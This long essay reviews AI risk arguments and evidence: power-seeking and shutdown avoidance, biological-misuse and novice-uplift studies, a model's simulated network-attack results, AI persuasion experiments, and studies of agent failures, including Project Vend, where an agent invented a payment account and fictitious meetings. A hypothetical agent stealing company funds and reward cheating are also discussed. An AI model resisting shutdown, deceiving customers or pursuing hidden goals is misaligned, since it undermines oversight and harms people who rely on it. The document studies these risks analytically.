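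The thesis doesn't support treating goals as a random draw. A cook could put any amount of salt in a soup, but this doesn't make most soups inedible, because cooks don't choose the amount at random. Likewise, the probability of a harmful goal depends on what developers train for, how well the training works and which systems they decide to release.

In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, thinks both sides of the debate between Russell and LeCun should have specified an environment and a set of beliefs about the AI's possible objectives. They could then have debated how likely seeking power was to be the best strategy, or to result from training.

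A small example shows how much depends on those beliefs. Suppose a robot can bring about A, B or C if it stays on, and only D if somebody switches it off. If all 24 ways of ranking the four outcomes are equally likely, its favourite requires it to stay on in 18 of them, or 75%. If it could bring about 99 outcomes by staying on instead of three, the figure would be 99%. But if developers successfully trained the robot to prefer D whenever somebody reached for the switch, the figure would be close to zero.

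Training usually gives developers an assistant that behaves roughly as they intended, but not always. Bostrom made a separate claim about likelihood, that an AI with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. He wrote this before language models learned from vast amounts of human writing. These models imitate human values fairly easily, but a model that talks like a considerate person may not have a considerate person's goals.

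### AGI as an illusion

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes a recent sceptical case in *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (*Journal of Cyber Policy*, December 2025). In an earlier version, the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), he objects to attributing human goals, desires and self-preservation to machines, and to assuming that superior powers of calculation would give a machine unlimited control over physical resources and institutions. He thinks the myth of an all-powerful AGI draws attention away from the risks of specific applications and encourages overregulation and central control of the digital economy.

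It is fair to accuse someone of humanizing machines if they think that a capable system must want to survive. But the accusation does not apply to Russell's example of a robot that fetches coffee, which would stop people from switching it off only because it can't fetch the coffee when it is off.

Mueller's point about calculation is stronger, and Pinker made a similar one earlier, quoting the computer scientist Ramez Naam. An AI that designs a faster chip still needs factories, energy and materials from around the world before it can run on one, so being good at reasoning isn't the same as having power. Carlsmith's definition of advanced capability partly answers this objection, because it specifies tasks that bring power, such as hacking and persuasion. A sceptic would then have to argue that even superhuman skill at those tasks wouldn't bring enough power to overcome human resistance.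 Carlsmith agrees that this is one of the steps that could fail.

The objection that AGI is an illusion is weaker against Carlsmith's argument than against Good's, because Carlsmith's doesn't depend on a machine that can do everything. A system could be poor at most human work and still meet all three of his conditions. Showing that "AGI" is incoherent wouldn't settle whether worrying about such systems takes attention away from present harms, because that question is about how governments spend their time.

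## Which dangers grow with which property

Loss of control depends heavily on agency, because a system that pursues nothing has no reason to resist correction. But when people use AI to do harm, the goal can come from the user, so a system with no goals might help somebody make a biological weapon if it knew enough biology.

Ideally, researchers would find out how much each property adds to a danger by raising it, holding the other two fixed and measuring the harm. They rarely can, because new models tend to differ from old ones in several ways at once. Researchers also can't let volunteers make weapons, so they measure substitutes, such as test scores or progress through a harmless laboratory procedure.

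### Biological misuse

Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is a language model for DNA. According to *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026), it was trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, to predict the next one in a sequence. Like a base model for text, it can write new sequences one letter at a time, and it has no evident goal. It is much narrower than a text model and has gaps even within genetics. When researchers tested whether it had learned how DNA folds inside a cell, it couldn't distinguish the sites that control the folding from random stretches of DNA.

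Developers can make such a model more capable without widening its domain or giving it goals. *ViroBench* (2026) compares how well versions of Evo 2 with 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters generate viral genes. On short genes, the largest base version succeeded about twice as often as the smallest, but its sequences were hardly any closer to the real ones. On medium-length genes, it did slightly worse than the 7-billion-parameter version. Size therefore helped a little, and the test only evaluated sequences on a computer, which is far from making a working virus.

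Evo 2's developers also excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) tests whether further training on those viruses undoes the precaution. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that users may be able to recover part of what developers filter out. If so, limiting a model's domain this way protects people only until someone with the data and some computing power decides to fill the gap.

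Specialists worry about the misuse of narrow AI tools that have no goals. In 2025 RAND, a research organisation, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published an index of AI biological tools. They found more than 1,100 tools released since 2019 and graded 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 as "red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "amber", meaning they needed a closer look. Some of the red tools predict mutations that might help a pandemic virus evade the immune system. Eight of the 13 were fully open source, so their developers can't withdraw them. The grades are judgements about potential misuse, not measurements of harm.

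General models create a different problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of experts, separates tools that let skilled people do worse things from models that let more people try. A simple formula shows why both matter:

expected harm = N · p · h

A specialized design tool mainly raises the harm that a successful attack would do. A general model that answers a beginner's questions mainly raises the number of people who might attempt an attack and the chance that each succeeds. Even a tiny chance of success can matter if many people might try. With made-up figures, 20 experts who each have a 1% chance would produce 0.2 successes on average, while 5,000 novices who each have a 0.01% chance would produce 0.5.

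### What novices can do with a general model

The best evidence on p comes from a laboratory study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both had the internet, and one also had the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

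Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This gives only limited reassurance, because the researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, against 55%) and got further through most procedures. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6, so the models may have lowered the novices' chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

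The same generation of models helped far more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems. Novices with language models were 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

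A gap between knowing and doing would explain both results. A model can describe how to keep cells alive, but a beginner still has to notice that the dish looks cloudy. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Beginners also struggled to get correct answers out of the models when choosing DNA fragments. The numbers from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because one measured accuracy on questions and the other measured finished laboratory work.

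Neither study can show which property helped, because a leading chatbot is both broad and capable. The participants also chose every step themselves, so the trials reveal little about agency. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the effect of adding scaffolds or connecting models to automated laboratories. Models have also improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

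### General agents with narrow tools

Biological tools usually need expert users, and a general agent might take the expert's place. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general models in scaffolds. Many of them picked a suitable tool for a stated function about 80% of the time, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The researchers then had them run EVEscape, which predicts which mutations help a virus escape immunity, and ESM3, which designs proteins. The agents could operate both, though not consistently, and their failures were often due to mishandled data.

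Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably improve the results, so the agents may have struggled more with carrying out a long task than with the biology. Because of companies' safeguards, models that people can use only through the developer's service often refused, especially when a question involved a dangerous virus. A refusal lowers the score even if the model could have answered.

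The Frontier Model Forum, which also helped to fund the novice trial, argues that agents and biological tools together may create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. An experiment with four groups of novices could test this. If s is the success rate in each group, the extra effect of the combination is

I = s(both) − s(tool only) − s(agent only) + s(neither)

Suppose 2% of novices succeed with neither the tool nor the agent, 3% with only the tool, 5% with only the agent, and 12% with both. The interaction I is then 12 − 3 − 5 + 2 = 6 percentage points, so half of the final success rate comes from combining the two. Hong and colleagues compared only two groups, and Lee and colleagues tested only agents, so the size of I for biological work is still a matter of judgement.

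### Cyberattack

The evidence about hacking is more direct because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave to selected organisations. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which require finding and exploiting a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model had completed any of these exercises before April 2025.

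The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. With only ten attempts, Mythos Preview's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

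Mythos Preview at first failed a simulated attack on industrial control systems because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came before them, so the failure was weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment. A later version completed the attack in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both then beat the faster trend.

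This ability does not seem to come from narrow training. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news article, reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that the skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. If so, hacking differs from protein folding, which AlphaFold's developers trained it specifically to do, and a company can't keep a strong coding agent from learning to hack just by leaving hacking out of its training tasks. Ordinary text and code contain a lot about security, though, so the model had already been exposed to the subject.

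Agency's contribution is harder to work out. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. A startup called AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, received one report of a minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. The model stood out at writing exploits, where it was about seven months ahead of the trend. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that they worried most about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks.

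Combining them takes many steps towards one goal, which sounds like agency, but the model could also be better at each separate step. The institute did vary how much text the model could process in an attempt, while keeping the model the same. Mythos Preview got further into the network with every increase, up to the limit of 100 million tokens. So the same knowledge is more dangerous when a model can keep working for longer, and whoever runs the model decides how long. A cleaner test of agency would have a human expert plan the attack and use the same model only for single steps. If that did nearly as well, the danger would come mostly from skill.

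Some evidence about real software has a similar problem. As Mythos Preview came into use, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than the 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use for this work, and spending more on searches would turn up more flaws with an older model too.

Malware can do enormous damage without any of the three properties. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in 2017, followed fixed instructions and cost businesses around $10 billion. Skilled people had to write it. A general agent that can find a weakness, write the exploit and move through the network would do that work for an attacker, so more people would be able to attack. In the institute's tests, the testers supplied the goal, so the results are more relevant to misuse than to whether a model would attack anyone unasked.

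### Persuasion

Persuasion is the danger studied in the largest experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted about something non-political.

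| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters chose the topics, did paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coached round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said in their place.

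The AI had been writing 294-word replies almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. Limiting the AI to human length and speed reduced its lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 points to zero, and reduced the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell the false claims from the true ones.

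Few studies come as close to changing one thing at a time. Slowing the AI left its knowledge and goal unchanged, so its lead must have come mostly from how fast it could supply arguments. That speed is part of its capability at the task, though not a part that many people have in mind when they worry about a brilliant manipulator.

In an earlier study, from 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much a model's persuasiveness depends on its size and how much on training it to persuade. The study covered 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people. Training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made them up to 27% more persuasive. Using larger models and tailoring messages to the individual made less difference. The methods that increased persuasiveness also tended to make the models less accurate. So a developer can make a model much more persuasive without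 making it more general. But some of that training favoured replies that were likely to be more persuasive, which means it selected outputs for their effects, so it may also have made the models slightly more agentic.

The effect of generality on persuasion is almost untested. The debate experiments used ten policies, and a system that could argue only about those ten might have done just as well. A general model can argue with almost anyone about almost any topic, so its breadth probably affects how many people it could persuade more than how much it could change each person's mind.

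The effects on opinion mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the last experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus after talking to an AI or to canvassers who had raised money for the same charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Fading matters less to a fundraiser or a fraudster, who needs only one decision, than to a political campaign. The researchers also paid participants, and few voters will spend 14 minutes reading a stranger's arguments for free.

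### Harm spread over many deployments

Some harm comes from many uses of AI that each do little damage. Chan, Salganik and colleagues raise this concern in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They call a system more agentic the more it can do without detailed instructions, affect the world without a person in between, pursue a goal and plan far ahead. They expected such systems to cause harms that emerge slowly or across a whole society, and to take decisions away from people. Their description covers action space and autonomy as well as agency, so we can't tell from it which of the three would cause these harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a narrower point, that autonomy gives people less chance to step in before an agent's mistake does damage.

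Harm can grow with the number of deployments even when the systems stay the same. At 500 million users, a harm that affects one person in 100,000 reaches 5,000 people. Shared models also make failures coincide. Suppose 10,000 companies each have a 1% chance of an AI failure on any day. If their failures are unrelated, about 100 companies have a failure each day. If they all use one model, and a flaw in it shows up on 1% of days, all 10,000 fail together on those days and none fail on the others. The average is the same, but emergency services and insurers would find 100 failures a day much easier to handle. Software doesn't have to be intelligent to cause widespread failures at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

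Narrow systems without goals can also do harm that builds up gradually. In Poland, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors who had started using a program that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of patients before the program was introduced, and in 22% afterwards when they worked without it. The researchers suspected that relying on the program had made the doctors less attentive, but the study was not randomized, so other changes in the clinics could account for some of the drop.

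Generality probably increases this kind of harm because one model is used for more jobs, so one flaw reaches tutors, lawyers and programmers. Agency could increase it by letting systems respond to each other's actions, although the trading programs in the Flash Crash did that with fixed rules. Researchers can't randomly assign societies to have more capable or more agentic AI. They could compare industries that adopted the same model at different times, but early adopters differ from the rest in other ways.

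### Whether AI must be general to be dangerous

*AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, argues that people who doubt that AGI is coming should still worry. It points out that an expert with bad intentions could use a model that knows only biology, and that "a toddler with a gun can still be deadly". It predicts that the first society-wide disasters will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere.

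The biological tools support this. The article's other examples are less clear because they are narrow abilities of general systems. It cites GPT-4o's extreme flattery, which may have contributed to several suicides, but people confided in GPT-4o partly because it could discuss almost anything. The best AI hackers are also general models. "Superhuman in one area and mediocre everywhere else" describes an uneven general model, which, unlike AlphaFold, can apply its best skill to whatever a user asks for and use tools to make up for some of its weaknesses.

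People on the other side, including Aguirre, hold that the gravest risks come from systems that combine all three properties. Whether they are right depends on which risks count as the gravest. Someone who intends harm can supply the goals and the general knowledge, so the AI has to supply only the missing skill. A pathogen that an expert designed with a narrow tool could kill millions. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, since attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders.

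If nobody intends the harm, the system has to do more of what causes it, so there is a much stronger case that the system needs several properties. Even then, it may not need full generality. The Transformer article grants that loss of control requires AGI, but Carlsmith's conditions require only planning, an understanding of power and great skill at some tasks that bring power.

Amodei considers cyber risk urgent now, biological risk perhaps urgent soon, and risk from autonomous AI not far behind. The evidence weakens in roughly the same order. Researchers have tested hacking in simulated attacks and biological risk in one laboratory trial and some proxies, while the case for loss of control rests mostly on argument. This order doesn't show how bad each danger could become, because the evidence is best for dangers that researchers can test safely.

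| Danger | Property it grows with | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse by experts | Capability, even in a narrow tool without goals | Moderate for the tools' abilities, from expert grading and computer tests; none on actual attacks |
| Biological misuse by novices | Generality and capability together, and perhaps agency when a model runs specialized tools | Mixed: a large benefit on computer tasks, a small and uncertain one in the laboratory |
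| Cyberattack | Capability and agency, which the tests cannot separate | Strong for poorly defended networks, weak for well-defended ones |
| Persuasion | Capability, mainly the rate of supplying arguments, and training to persuade | Strong for immediate effects, weak for lasting ones; almost none on generality or agency |
| Harm spread over many deployments | The number of uses, which generality probably increases, and autonomy | Weak: arguments, single incidents and studies without random assignment |

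## What the failures of AI agents show

People often judge AI agents by their failures. An agent that orders the wrong stock or abandons a task halfway is not necessarily weak or without a real goal, because an agent can fail for at least four reasons. Suppose somebody asks an agent to book the cheapest train ticket and it books an expensive one.

| Reason | What happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
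| Missing ability | It can't work out which fares are valid at weekends | Ask it only about weekend fares |
| Unused ability | It could compare ten fares but stopped after two | Ask it only to compare fares, and see whether it checks more of them |
| A different aim | Its training rewarded short conversations, so it took the first acceptable fare | See whether its mistakes keep making conversations shorter |
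| A poor scaffold | The software showed it only the first page of results | Give the same model better software |

An agent's failure shows weakness only if the agent lacked the ability to succeed. An agent that looked at only two fares before booking may be more capable than its booking suggests. This matters for safety because someone else could get much better results from the same model with a new prompt or better tools.

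An agent's failure also doesn't show that it has no goal. A beginner who loses at chess was still trying to win, and ChaosGPT was too incompetent for its failure to show whether it was pursuing its goals in earnest. An agent might also fail at its assigned task because it was pursuing some other goal.

### Ability that an agent doesn't use

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate unused ability from missing ability. They score goal-directedness, or how fully a system uses its abilities towards a given goal, as

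GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the agent's average result on a task, R₀ is the average result of choosing actions at random, and R* is the best average result that a system with the agent's abilities could get. An agent that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, and one that does no better than random choice scores 0. A score above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the agent could do.

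Suppose the task is to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and two agents each build a 16.5 cm tower. If the first agent could have built an 18 cm tower, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.5, because it achieved half of the improvement over random choices that it was capable of. If the second agent couldn't have built a taller tower, its score is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.

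Everitt and colleagues had language models stack simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, in four tasks.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks, then build the tallest possible two-block tower | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Given the heights, state how to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
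| Plan and execute | Do the same and also build the towers, with random interference | The same three, and building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All of the above |

The interference in the plan-and-execute task made one move in five go wrong at random and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to one update in five.

Measurements were noisy, with a typical error of 10% of the block's height. A single measurement of an 8 cm block would be off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 would be off by about 0.2 cm. The instructions told the models that repeated measurements would help.

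To estimate R* for the tallest-tower task, Everitt and colleagues asked each model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always stacked the two blocks it believed to be tallest. The average height of the simulated towers is their estimate of R*, the height the model could have reached if it had measured as carefully as it did when measuring was its only task.

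The study tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on every task and every separate ability, using three, four or five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, went ahead without them and built a poor tower.

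Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least one task, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their remaining shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. They also scored very high on the plan-and-execute task, which no model did perfectly. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost flawless at building a specified arrangement but no better than the others at the whole task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness. Separate checks suggested that the extra text in longer tasks didn't cause the shortfalls.

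The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar on a test of persistence, in which a tower fell partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence that goal-directedness is a stable trait of a model, at least on block-stacking tasks.

Encouragement had a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, its towers fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

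Everitt and colleagues state several assumptions that the method depends on. A model has to understand how the small jobs fit into the large one, or else poor planning would look like a lack of effort. Judging by the logs, the models nearly always understood this, though in three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. The method also assumes that a small job takes less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model is careless even when measuring is its only job, R* comes out too low and its score too high. In the example above, the agent with a perfect score might have been equally lazy in both tests.

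The score also measures only how well a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly, and stopping its measurements early would serve that aim. The experiment is therefore better at showing whether a model lacks an ability than at showing whether a model that has the ability is failing to use it or pursuing a different aim. It used a single simple environment, no scaffold beyond the basic loop, and models that companies have since replaced several times.

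### Good moves on a wrong map

A capable, goal-directed agent can still choose badly if it misunderstands its situation, just as a driver with an old map may head for a bridge that no longer exists. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* by combining tests of behaviour with probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity.

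OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square on grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, moving one square at a time around walls. It received the whole grid as text. It chose an optimal move less often as grids got larger and walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model wasn't relying on a habit such as moving right.

The model's behaviour did depend on objects that looked like goals. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key in place, the model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its bad moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from descriptions of games that keys lead to progress. If so, this was a small case of a different aim interfering with the assigned one.

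They then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity just before it started reasoning. The probe got about 70% to 75% of squares right. It reconstructed walls poorly, but its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues used this map to check whether each bad move would have been a good one if the map had been accurate. On average, this was true of 57.9% of the bad moves, ranging from 37% on the densest grids to 88% on sparse ones. They conclude that many of the failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

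That is plausible, but the figure may be too high. There are only four possible moves, so some bad moves will match the reconstructed map by luck. Overall, the model's moves fitted the reconstructed map slightly less well than the real grid (about 83% against 87%), which isn't what one would expect if the model were acting on exactly that map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to forcing the probe to pick a single square each for the model and the goal. Allowing several candidate squares improved the fit, but so will any method that accepts more moves as correct.

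The larger uncertainty is whether the model uses the information that the probe finds, since a model may contain accurate information that it never uses. When the researchers altered the relevant internal activity one layer at a time, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, and then only at certain positions in the text.

Probes also found signs that the model had rough plans. After the model had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before it had reasoned, another probe predicted its next five moves exactly 7% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing.

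### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Another way to investigate failures is to repeat a task many times and see whether the agent keeps making the same mistake. An agent with the wrong goal should miss in a consistent direction, whereas a confused one should miss in all directions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement, using a standard formula from statistics:

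error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. Suppose a shop needs 100 cans of cola a week. One agent orders 110 every week, so its bias is 10 and its variance is 0. Another orders 90 or 110 at random, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 100. Both have a mean squared error of 100, which is the square of the bias plus the variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second.

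They measured it on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, on real programming problems with automatic tests, and on questions about safety, such as whether a model would resist being shut down. They usually collected at least 30 attempts per question, and for multiple-choice answers they used a version of the formula suited to probabilities. The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

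The clearest result was that, in every setting, the more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts that ran longer than the median were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors varied much more. Even this comparison doesn't show that reasoning causes the variation. Another critic pointed out that for some questions, a long argument can make more of the wrong answers look plausible than a short one can, whichever model is answering.

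Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced the scattered share slightly, except in Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging many answers from o4-mini reduced the variance much more, roughly halving it each time the number of answers doubled. But an agent can't average an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

The effect of model size was mixed. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as scattered, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers also surveyed people about various animals, humans,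 organizations and AI models, and people judged the more intelligent ones to be less coherent.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

### Whether misaligned goals are the lesser concern

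Hägele and colleagues think that research should pay relatively more attention to mistakes in the goals that developers train for, such as a reward that a model can earn by cheating, and relatively less to a perfect optimizer with a goal that its developers never intended. This is a narrower claim than that people should worry less about AI systems with bad goals. They also warn that badly specified training goals could become the main source of error in very capable models, because the other sources would shrink.

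RobertM (2026) criticised even this reading in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post. One complaint is that "incoherent" ordinarily describes somebody who can't pursue a goal, while the study uses it for the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent" even though it was almost never wrong. By the same measure, a broken program that always gave the same wrong answer would be perfectly "coherent".

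RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones, so the emphasis on growing incoherence is misleading. In the experiment with small networks, the smaller ones missed the target because they were unable to reach it, so their failure is not evidence of what a model with a different aim would do.

One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of these points and suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name. Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent".

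A rare but deliberate failure would also look incoherent by their measure. Suppose an agent manages a company's accounts properly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and in the other run carries out a careful plan to steal the money. If a proper run scores 0 and a theft scores 1, the average is 0.001, so bias² is 0.000001 and the variance is about 0.000999. The variance makes up 99.9% of the error, even though the theft was goal-directed. If one particular instruction always triggered the theft, testers who repeated that instruction would find only bias, but they would have to know which instruction to repeat.

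A fixed goal can also produce scattered results if the testers measure the wrong thing. For example, if a burglar robs a different street every night, the addresses vary widely even though the aim is always the same. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only where there was a known right answer, and they say this limits what they can conclude about hidden or open-ended goals.

The finding about length still suggests that an agent that needs a hundred correct steps to do harm may well fail through its own mistakes, as AutoGPT did. How much protection this gives depends on the agent's overall failure rate, which developers are working hard to reduce. The finding is little evidence of which goals a more reliable agent would have.

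### Claude's shop

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The experiment, called Project Vend, is a good case for applying these distinctions because the agent worked for weeks with real customers. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office messaging system, while people did the restocking. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the purpose given at the start of its instructions: "Your task is to generate profits".

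Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports that it found suppliers for unusual products quickly and refused requests for dangerous items, but made many mistakes that a human manager wouldn't. The table lists some of these mistakes with their most likely explanations, and tests that could show whether those explanations are right.

| Mistake | Most likely reason | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| It told customers to pay into an account that it had made up | Missing ability, since it couldn't reliably keep facts straight over long periods | Ask for the account details early and late in a long run |
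| It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid | A poor scaffold, and prices quoted without research | Show it the purchase price next to every item |
| It passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online | Unused ability | Ask the same model, with no shop to run, whether to accept the offer |
| It agreed to stop giving discounts, then resumed within days | A different aim, pleasing customers, or poor memory | Remind it of its decision before each sale |

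The soft drink is the clearest case of a gap between what the model could do and what it did. A model that can solve university mathematics problems can subtract 15 from 100, but Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind, and so earned nothing. Anthropic suspected that training to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree with customers. On this view, Claudius had a goal, since it had been told to make a profit, but it also had a strong habit of accommodating whoever was talking to it.

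One episode is hard to put in any of the four categories. At the end of March 2025, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs, claimed to have signed a contract at the home address of the Simpsons, and told customers that it would deliver their orders in person wearing a blue blazer. It then tried to alert Anthropic's security staff. It recovered after deciding that it had all been an April Fool's joke, citing a meeting that never took place. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode.

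Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, browse suppliers' websites and collect payment before ordering. It also had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop expanded to New York and London, and weekly losses became rare.

Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes. If so, much of the ability was already there. But the company changed the model, the tools and the instructions over the same period, and staff had also begun to tire of pestering Claudius for discounts, so it is impossible to tell from the result how much each change contributed. Running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools and Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones would have helped to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold.

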